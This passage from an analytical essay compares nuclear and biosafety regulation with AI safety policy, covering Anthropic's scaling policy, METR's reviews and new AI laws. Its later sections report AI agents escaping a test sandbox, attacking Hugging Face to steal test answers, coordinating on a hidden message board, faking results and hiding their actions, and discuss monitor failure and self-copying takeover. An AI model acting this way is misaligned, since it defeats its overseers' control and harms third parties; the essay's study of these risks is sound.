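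An accident record can disprove a claim that accidents are rare much more easily than it can confirm one. Raju cites Boeing's estimate that the batteries in its 787 airliner would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours. It happened twice in the first 52,000. If it had not happened in that time, engineers could have concluded only that the rate was below about 1 in 17,000 flight hours. Raju also points out that India's reactor record, which Indian officials have called impeccable, covered only 394 reactor-years. Even if Indian reactors melted down once in 1,000 reactor-years, there would be about a two in three chance of no meltdown in that time.

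Near misses are more common than meltdowns, so they can expose errors in risk estimates sooner. Before workers found the hole at Davis-Besse, NRC staff had accepted an estimate that delaying the inspection would add about 5 in a million to the chance of core damage. Afterwards, the agency estimated a chance of about 6 in 1,000 that the plant's condition would have led to core damage. The second figure covers a longer period, but that cannot explain a thousandfold difference.

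### Laboratories without a denominator

Even a simple accident rate can't be calculated for laboratories, because nobody knows how many could have had an escape. Researchers have found 16 published pathogen escapes between 2000 and 2021. If there were 1,000 laboratories, the rate would be about one escape per 1,400 laboratory-years. If there were 50,000, it would be one per 69,000. Unreported escapes would raise both rates by an unknown amount. The rule of three can't be used either, because it also requires knowing how many chances there were for an accident.

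Counts of minor reactor incidents have a similar problem. In the lists that Rose and Sweeting used, American reactors had 54 accidents and incidents, while the rate in other countries would predict about 15. Either American plants were less safe or Americans reported more. The IAEA could help settle this, but according to *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), it publishes no historical database of the events it rates. The researchers behind that paper had to assemble their own.

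### Accidents as a normal result

When there are too few accidents to count, another approach is to ask what kind of system has them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them. These systems have two properties:

- **Complex interactions:** small failures combine in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see at the time.
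- **Tight coupling:** one step follows another so quickly that nobody has time to work out what is happening.

Perrow thought that nuclear reactors, nuclear weapons and genetic engineering were both complex and tightly coupled. He called their accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent. A university is complex but not tightly coupled, since people there usually have time to sort out a misunderstanding, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple enough that everyone understands why it broke.

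A fire in a Wyoming missile silo in 2008 fits his description. According to Weaver, it started through a combination of a power interruption, a battery charger leaking hydrogen, stale air, a flammable shotgun case and a lot of duct tape. An analyst would be unlikely to include that combination in an event tree. The warhead was undamaged, but nobody knew about the fire for five days.

Perrow also warned that safety devices add complexity. The loose plate that caused fuel to melt in the Michigan reactor in 1966 was a late safety addition. He did not think better management could solve the problem. Tight coupling requires strict central control, while complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, and he doubted that any organisation could do both. He concluded that society should give up nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and restrict genetic engineering.

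### The reply from the flight deck

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, began studying organisations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory would lead one to expect. They looked at air traffic control, a Californian nuclear plant and the Navy's aircraft carriers, and called these high-reliability organisations.

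The carriers seemed to do what Perrow thought impossible. In quiet periods, officers gave orders in the usual way. When aircraft were landing every minute or so, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. The researchers also found constant training, overlapping checks, rewards for people who admitted mistakes, and leaders who put safety first. In their view, an organisation with enough overlapping checks can be reliable even if its individual parts are not.

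The group chose to study organisations with good records, so its research could not show that their habits caused those records. An organisation heading for disaster might have the same habits. Researchers in the group have replied that they never promised such organisations would be free of accidents.

### Sagan's test

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a hard case for Perrow's theory, because the military had money, discipline and an apparently excellent record. Both theories could explain why there had been no accidental nuclear explosion or accidental war, so Sagan looked for near misses and examined how the military had responded to them.

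He found many that outsiders had not known about. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, that was climbing a fence. The alarm spread to other bases. At one in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed fighters. An officer stopped them by driving towards the planes and flashing the car's headlights.

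Sagan's analysis of the 1968 crash near Thule is his best evidence that backups can create new dangers. The bomber was there partly to watch the base's early-warning radar, so that commanders could tell a broken communication line from an attack. If the bomber had hit the radar and one of its bombs had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with both the bomber and the radar and received signs of a nuclear explosion. Together, these could have looked very much like an attack. Sagan found no sign that the planners had considered this danger.

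He concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. He also thought both theories paid too little attention to self-interest, because units often hid their mistakes or presented them as successes, and so did not learn from them.

This conclusion is reasonable but not decisive, because people can read the same near miss in opposite ways. Someone in the Berkeley group could say that the officer with the headlights was the kind of overlapping check that keeps such organisations safe. Sandia's engineers similarly disagreed about whether the switch at Goldsboro had worked as designed or had barely prevented a disaster. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute with a clean record, because Perrow gives no date by which the accident must happen.

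### Evidence that would separate the theories

A better test would be to rate many plants for complexity and coupling before anything goes wrong, rate their management separately, and then compare their serious near misses. If Perrow is right, complex plants should do worse even when their management is excellent, whereas the Berkeley group's view implies that management should explain most of the difference. Researchers could also check whether plants have fewer near misses after adding backup systems, and whether the same causes recur.

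The reactor data partly support both sides. Rose and Sweeting estimate that the chance of an accident or incident fell from 1% per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.4% in 2010, which suggests that operators learn. Sornette and colleagues found that the rate of damaging events fell by about 70% after Chernobyl, but once an event had begun, it was as likely as before to become extremely expensive. Events costing over $1 billion were also about a hundred times more frequent than risk assessments implied. Operators seem to have become better at preventing the first failure but not at stopping the later ones, where Perrow expected trouble.

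The largest accidents matter most, and they are very rare. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) estimates a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, so researchers may wait a long time for more data.

The causes of past accidents are more useful for now. At Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Davis-Besse (a near miss), somebody had seen a warning sign years earlier. Perrow's theory is about combinations of failures that nobody could have foreseen, and he accepted that many disasters have more ordinary causes. These three cases are a better fit for Sagan's point about self-interest and failure to learn than for the claim that such accidents are unavoidable.

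## Safety rules that AI developers and lawmakers have borrowed

AI developers have even less of an accident record to learn from than reactor operators, because no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. They have therefore borrowed safety rules from older industries. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a voluntary safety policy modelled partly on biosafety levels, and other companies followed with their own. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the British research centre GovAI, these policies then served as a foundation for laws in the European Union, California and New York.

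### From safety levels to written arguments

The first version of Anthropic's policy sorted AI models into "AI safety levels". Level 1 was for models that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. Level 2 covered the chatbots of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but offered little more help than a search engine. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or could act on their own to a limited extent. Anthropic put off defining the higher levels. Each level required its own safeguards, and the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time.

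A biologist usually knows which microbe is in the dish, but an AI developer can find out what a new model can do only by testing it. In October 2024 Anthropic therefore began using separate terms for what a model could do ("capability thresholds") and for the protections around it (safety levels). Biologists similarly distinguish a microbe's risk group from the biosafety level of the laboratory.

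Anthropic first used its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. Eight days earlier, it had decided that level 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that few employees could do this and that the main danger was users getting around the safeguards. That may be right, but a laboratory that is about to open cannot change the definition of biosafety level 3 in this way.

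In February 2026 the company stopped defining levels for future models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, explains that fixed lists of controls had proved "overly rigid". It instead recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument for safety at each of four thresholds:

| What the AI can do | What the developer should show |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
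| Replace the rare experts needed to create new weapons of this kind | The same, even for well-funded groups |
| Sabotage important work, because people rely on it heavily and give it wide access | It will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Replace the company's researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | Users, thieves, company insiders and the AI itself are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

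The World Health Organization dropped its four biosafety levels in 2020 for a similar reason. The change has the same drawback, because outsiders find it harder to check an argument than a list.

Anthropic also weakened its promise to pause. It now commits to delaying a model at the fourth threshold in only two situations: when it has a clear lead over its competitors, or when all of them have strong protections that it has yet to match. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause. The company argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. The NRC, which licenses every power company's reactors, does not let one company run an unsafe reactor on the grounds that its competitors' reactors are worse. Anthropic says in its policy that AI also needs outside bodies to govern every leading developer.

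### Putting numbers on the risk

No AI developer or regulator appears to have adopted an overall limit like Walske's one in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how a developer could set one. The developer would first decide how much risk is acceptable, for example by limiting how much a model may raise the chance of a cyberattack that does a given amount of damage. It would then work out which model abilities would push the risk over that limit, and base everyday decisions on whether a model has them, because abilities are easier to measure than probabilities. The paper argues that regulators should eventually set the limits, since they have more legitimacy than companies.

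*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) proposes adapting the method that reactor analysts use. A developer would list an AI system's abilities, knowledge and access, trace how each could lead to harm, and estimate the likelihood and severity of that harm in broad bands. The developer would also have to record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

Suppose a company's AI agents attempt serious sabotage in one task in a million. An automatic monitor misses one attempt in 100, and human reviewers miss one in ten of those that remain. The chance that a given task ends in undetected sabotage is:

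1/1,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000,000

If the chance of an undetected case of sabotage is one in a billion per task, a company whose agents carry out a billion tasks a year should expect about one such case every year. The calculation also assumes that the monitor and the reviewers fail independently. Reactor analysts can look up how often pumps fail, but nobody has a comparable record for sabotage by AI.

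Campos and colleagues' *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) relies on paired measurements of how dangerous a model is and how well its protections work. For example, a developer might decide that if a model passes half of a set of sabotage tests, its monitors must catch 99% of staged sabotage attempts. The developer would do most of this work before the final training run, when changing its plans is still fairly easy. It would also need people to manage each risk and others, independent of them, to check their work.

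### Who has to be convinced

*Affirmative Safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposes giving AI developers the same burden of proof as reactor applicants. A regulator would set the acceptable level of risk, and a developer would have to show that a high-risk system stays below that level before building or releasing it. Besides good test results, the developer would need evidence about how the system works inside and how it was trained, and about the developer's own security, safety culture and emergency plans.

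Anthropic already writes a document of this kind, but no regulator approves it. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report describing what its models can do, how it protects against the dangers, how much risk remains and why the benefits justify that risk. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer" then decide whether it is good enough and whether to go ahead. The board and a separate trust must also approve the report if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI creates similar risks anyway.

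The policy requires an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed the fourth threshold and the public report omits too much for readers to judge it. Anthropic has invited reviewers more often than the policy requires.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fourth threshold matters for accidental misalignment because faster research leaves less time to find a fault in one model before that model helps build the next. Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and AI itself is plausibly a substantial cause. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double speed is equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), because it contains two years' progress.

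METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of the company's reports on this risk. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey.

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two "plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought the public wording understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but finds it plausible that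 they had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold".

By then METR had also done a much larger study. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

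The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Using test scores alone, the team estimated 1.9 times, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. The estimate was 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up.

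That range is too wide to show whether the pace had doubled, and most of the evidence that might have settled the question is missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up. METR was free to reveal when a redaction mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

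Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its study, Anthropic declared the threshold met. In its amended filing for a share sale, the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that METR's work had some influence.

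Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. The company's plans for this stage include ambitious security projects, detailed records of all critical AI development, systematic checks for misalignment and a risk report reviewed by at least one outside expert.

### What a reactor inspector could have done

The NRC also keeps trade secrets and security details from the public, so secrecy is not the main difference between this case and nuclear regulation. NRC staff, however, can read that information and act on it.

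| | NRC at a reactor | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A legal right | By invitation |
| Staff | At least two permanent inspectors per plant, plus visiting specialists | About two and a half people for eleven weeks |
| Control over what the public sees | The NRC decides, within the law | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| Response to a bad result | Fines, a shutdown order or refusal of a licence | Publishing its conclusions |

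If an NRC inspector found that a plant's public safety report was more reassuring than its private one, the agency could demand an explanation and keep the plant closed until it got one. METR could only publish its disagreement. In this respect it is more like INPO, which could criticise the Peach Bottom plant but not close it.

METR's terms improved during the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review, although Anthropic redacted nothing. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company had also signed a White House accord in which AI developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent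 chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared evaluators such as METR to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff, some of them have close friends at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. The last objection is the strongest, since a bank cannot remove its supervisors. The friendships are a conflict of interest, but they did not stop METR from criticising two of Anthropic's risk reports in one year.

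Legal powers alone would not be enough. The inspectors at Davis-Besse had all the access they needed but did not understand what they saw. METR has the expertise they lacked but none of the NRC's powers. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz endorses the idea. A subpoena could at least put the redacted evidence before people with legal authority.

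### Duties in law

Europe, California and New York have made some of these voluntary practices compulsory.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | In force for new general-purpose models since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
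| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. A company that signs the code must define levels of risk in advance, decide whether each model's risk is acceptable, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it is released. It must usually bring in independent evaluators as well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, but the act still applies to it.

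The European Commission comes closest to having a reactor regulator's powers. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. But these powers mainly concern models on sale in Europe, and may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. METR found much of its evidence of acceleration in this kind of internal use.

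California's law mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, report on each major new model and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They don't need a licence or an outside review, and the law sets no limit on risk, so a company can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. The maximum fine for a violation is less than the NRC can impose for a violation that lasts three days. An earlier Californian bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

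California's definition of a reportable incident is better suited to misalignment. It includes losing control of a model if someone is killed or injured. It also covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, even if nobody is hurt, so some near misses are reportable. However, a company can report only the deceptions it notices.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warn that officials do not agree on what "loss of control" means. Under the EU code it may be reversible, but the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review, uses the term for cases with no clear way to regain control. Reports that use different definitions would be as hard to combine as the counts of laboratory infections. Stix and colleagues suggest three grades: deviations that are fairly easy to contain, serious events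 that people can contain only at great cost, and permanent loss of control, such as one that ends in human extinction.

Someone also has to investigate incidents. METR's *Updates* page lists a July 2026 proposal for what outside investigators should ask and what access they would need after an AI agent defies its users. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy, which already oversees the safety of nuclear warheads, assess the likelihood of a loss of control over AI.

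### Safety culture at the AI companies

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October 2026 and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026).

Robinson was well placed to see how the company handled bad news, but one person's account cannot show how common the problem is. OpenAI's reply is also weak evidence without records like those nuclear assessors check, which here would include when the company last delayed a release for safety reasons. No one appears to have published a survey of AI companies comparable to the one of 63 American nuclear sites.

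Company policies, laws and codes set out some of the conditions for a good safety culture. Anthropic's policy lets staff report violations anonymously and bars contracts that would stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. California protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and the EU code calls for companies to promote a "healthy risk culture". Letting outsiders look for faults is better evidence of a good safety culture than written rules, because the company risks embarrassment. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI allowed METR to attack the systems they use to monitor their AI agents, and METR found new weaknesses in both.

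### Limiting capability directly

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that leading developers agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability. No developer would pass that limit without showing that its safeguards were adequate. The developers would then set a higher limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), the two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

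OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as someone choosing between ten equally likely ones. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would set a minimum perplexity.

Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But Kaplan argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. A limit on perplexity would also push them towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. This can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text.

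A limit on perplexity resembles the cap that reactor licences put on a plant's power. The reactor cap works because a reactor's power largely determines how much heat the operators have to remove after a shutdown. Outsiders can also check a model's perplexity, which is an advantage over an argument about safety. But two models with the same perplexity may differ greatly in what they can do and in whether they are misaligned, so Kaplan's objection is serious. A limit based on several measures would be harder to game, though companies would have to let someone verify them. In September, Amodei described embedded evaluators as the key step in verifying any agreement to slow down. That would work only if developers let evaluators publish enough for rivals to trust the result, but in METR's case Anthropic redacted much of the evidence to keep it from those rivals.

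## Where the comparison with misaligned AI holds and where it fails

Developers and lawmakers who borrow these rules are assuming that what works for reactors or viruses will also work for AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorted them into four groups by the problem they address:

- how scientists and governments handled nuclear technology in its first years
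- how rival states can avoid a dangerous race or a war
- which international agencies and treaties might help
- how a country can make its own industry safe

The fourth group matters most for accidents and is relatively new. Hatz finds it "quite optimistic" about adapting methods that have worked elsewhere.

Critics object that the two technologies are too different. A nuclear weapon is one kind of device, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is harder to find and count than uranium, private companies develop most of it, and it changes faster than agencies can write rules. Hiroshima also left little doubt that nuclear weapons were dangerous, while governments still disagree about how dangerous AI is. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, AI Frontiers, 2025) adds that thinking of AI in nuclear terms inflates expectations and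 distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without supplying a plan to copy. Nuclear strategy gives researchers concepts for describing a race, and the bold plans of the 1940s make bold plans for AI easier to discuss. The differences are useful too. Computer chips, unlike uranium, are not radioactive, so if AI is to be limited by controlling chips, inspectors will need another way to find hidden ones.

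This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't help regulators much in choosing rules, because the analogy counts as useful whether or not a particular nuclear method would work for AI. Regulators have to decide whether it would work separately for each method.

### Safety without known physics

A weak link protects a bomb in a fire because engineers know the temperature at which the link fails. Gravity pulls control rods into a reactor. Nobody understands modern AI models well enough to build in a similar safeguard. Developers cannot name a component that will stop working whenever the model pursues the wrong aims, let alone measure how reliably it stops.

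Part of the idea still applies outside the model. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting an AI system's access and permissions to the minimum its task requires. A system with no connection to the power grid cannot black out a city, whatever its aims. This protection works even if nobody understands the fault, so it is less like a weak link than like an early bomb whose core stayed outside until shortly before use. It also helps against ordinary malfunctions, which Stix and colleagues think might still happen occasionally even if someone solved misalignment.

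But these limits are mostly software, and software has flaws. On 9 July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's models began breaking out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the test's answers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Companies also have reasons to loosen the limits. The armed forces gave up removable cores partly because they wanted weapons ready for immediate use, and an AI agent is more useful if it can act without asking first. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems steadily more access.

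### Copies of one model as barriers

After leaving OpenAI, David Robinson argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" for releases of the most advanced models (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

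Extra safety layers help much less if they fail together, as two strong links made from the same bad metal might. AI developers often use one AI to check another. Copies of the same model have had the same training and probably have the same blind spots, so extra copies may catch little that the first one missed.

Copies may also cooperate, which pumps and valves cannot do. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the July attack and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, even though OpenAI had been running them in separate environments. They also found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face. Earlier accounts had suggested one or two attackers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

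The incident shows that running copies separately is not enough to make them independent. It does not show that an AI monitor would side with the system it monitors, because none of these agents was supposed to monitor another.

Like reactor designers, AI developers can make their barriers less likely to fail together by combining different kinds, such as human reviewers, ordinary software and models from other companies. Multiplying failure rates to estimate the chance that every barrier fails carries over less well. Models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text, so an estimate that treats their failures as independent deserves little confidence.

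### Evidence for a licence

A company applying for a reactor licence can assume that a pipe in an experiment behaves like a pipe in the plant. Advanced AI models, however, often detect when they are being tested, so one that behaves well in a test may behave differently in use.

Tests can show that an AI model is unsafe more easily than they can show that it is safe, just as an accident record can disprove a claim of safety more easily than confirm it. The July attack, for example, happened during a test of hacking ability and revealed something OpenAI needed to know.

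Some of the researchers in Hatz's review suggest formal verification where feasible, which means proving mathematically that software meets a specification. A model cannot influence the proof by behaving well. But the proof requires a written specification, and nobody knows how to state "pursues only the aims its developers intended" precisely enough to prove it.

A regulator can still require the developer to prove that its system is safe, as the NRC does with a reactor, but the developer of a very capable model may have no way to prove it. Under a strict rule, the developer would then have to wait. Supporters of licensing would say the rule is meant to have this effect, while opponents would call it a ban.

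### When nobody can learn from the first accident

Regulators learned about small coolant leaks from the accident at Three Mile Island, and the US Air Force ended its airborne alert after the Thule crash. But nobody could learn from an AI accident that killed everyone or put AI permanently beyond human control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that humanity may get only one chance to avoid such an accident.

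Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. The physicists could not learn by trial and error, so they used what they knew about nuclear reactions to calculate that the atmosphere would not burn. An AI developer could adopt Compton's limit but has no equivalent calculation to show that its system meets it.

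Smaller accidents may give some warning of a disaster. In May 2026 METR published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents from the major developers had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents faked results, and some tried to hide what they had done. This many warnings before a first disaster would be useful to a laboratory or power company, provided that somebody acted on them.

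OpenAI was slow to act on its own. One of its teams noticed an agent using a message board in late May, and the company missed several chances to catch the activity before the attack (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). In July, OpenAI took at least a week to realise its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Babcock & Wilcox similarly had its engineers' memos for more than a year before the Three Mile Island accident.

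Unlike a reactor, an AI agent may also try to hide its failures. If the number of reported incidents falls, the agents may have become safer or just better at avoiding notice. The older method of learning from mistakes should work for accidents that people can detect and contain, but it offers much less protection against a system that behaves well until people can no longer stop it.

### More like a pathogen than a reactor

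A reactor accident can do only limited harm because the core holds a fixed amount of radioactive material, which decays. Most of the harm falls fairly near the plant. Chernobyl's fallout reached Sweden but did not multiply there. An escaped virus multiplies, and a misaligned AI system might too if it could copy itself to other computers. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months, but Franzen is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill each other.

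Fast detection matters much more for a hazard that multiplies. If an AI system doubles its number of copies every day and its developer takes a week to notice, one copy will have become 128.

The comparison with a pathogen is imperfect. A misaligned AI system might be easier to stop than influenza, because advanced models need powerful chips, many of them in large data centres that people can find and switch off. It might also be harder to stop, because it could plan ways around the response, which a virus cannot do.

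Biosafety is still the better guide here. After the smallpox death in Birmingham, governments reduced the number of laboratories that held the virus. The same reasoning would support tracking every copy of a dangerous model and allowing few organisations to hold one. These controls would fail if someone forgot a copy, as NIH did with its vials of smallpox, and would fail completely if someone published the model.

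### Developers outside the rules

A country that regulates its reactors well protects its own people from most of the danger, even if other countries are careless. Domestic regulation protects them less when the hazard spreads across borders. Suppose nine careful AI developers each have a 0.01% chance per year of causing a global catastrophe, and a tenth, in a country without rules, has a 1% chance. The combined risk is about 1.09% a year. Making the nine careful developers perfectly safe would reduce it only to 1%, while halving the tenth developer's risk would reduce it to about 0.59%.

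National rules are still worth having if they cover the most advanced developers, who will probably be the first to build anything capable of a catastrophe. But the rules may also slow those developers down and let a less careful rival catch up. Hatz describes a model of such races by Stafford and colleagues, in which closely matched rivals are especially dangerous. In that model, spending more on safety can raise the total risk because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner.

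A leading developer also can't count on keeping its methods secret until it has made them safe. Soviet spies infiltrated the American atomic bomb project, and the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that developers should not put off safety research until just before they build very powerful AI. By then, rivals would be too close behind to allow much time for it.

In September 2026, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both called for AI development to slow down, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). But whoever ignores a voluntary slowdown gains on everyone else, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out.

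Several works in Hatz's review therefore propose controlling the supply of advanced chips, which few companies can make. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", for example, member countries would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI widely and together restrict other countries' access to chips. That would give those countries a reason to join. Chip controls would be less effective against a model that someone had already published, since running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

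Outsiders may also see such a scheme as a way to keep them behind. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. The later non-proliferation treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. Historians quoted in RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* observe that governments adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. For the same reason, an AI treaty would probably be weaker than the danger warrants.

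### Threats of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think rival states could restrain each other without a treaty. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

According to the argument for deterrence, the first state to build superintelligence might be able to dominate even rivals with nuclear weapons, so those rivals would sabotage the project first, covertly if possible and by open attack if necessary. Since every state can foresee this, none makes the attempt. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so the task is to make those threats stable.

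Critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the threats would work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could do enough damage without using nuclear weapons. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that projects may become so well protected that only missile strikes could stop them, which would make any crisis much more dangerous.

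Even if the threats were credible, they would reach only some of the ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

| Danger | Could a threat of sabotage help? |
|---|---|
| A state tries to dominate others through superintelligence | Yes, if its rivals can see the project and stop it |
| A state knowingly takes a step that its rivals consider too risky | Perhaps, because someone has to decide to take it |
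| A developer releases a misaligned system that everyone believes is safe | No, because nobody sees a reason to threaten or to stop |
| A misaligned system has already spread | No, because the threat has come too late |
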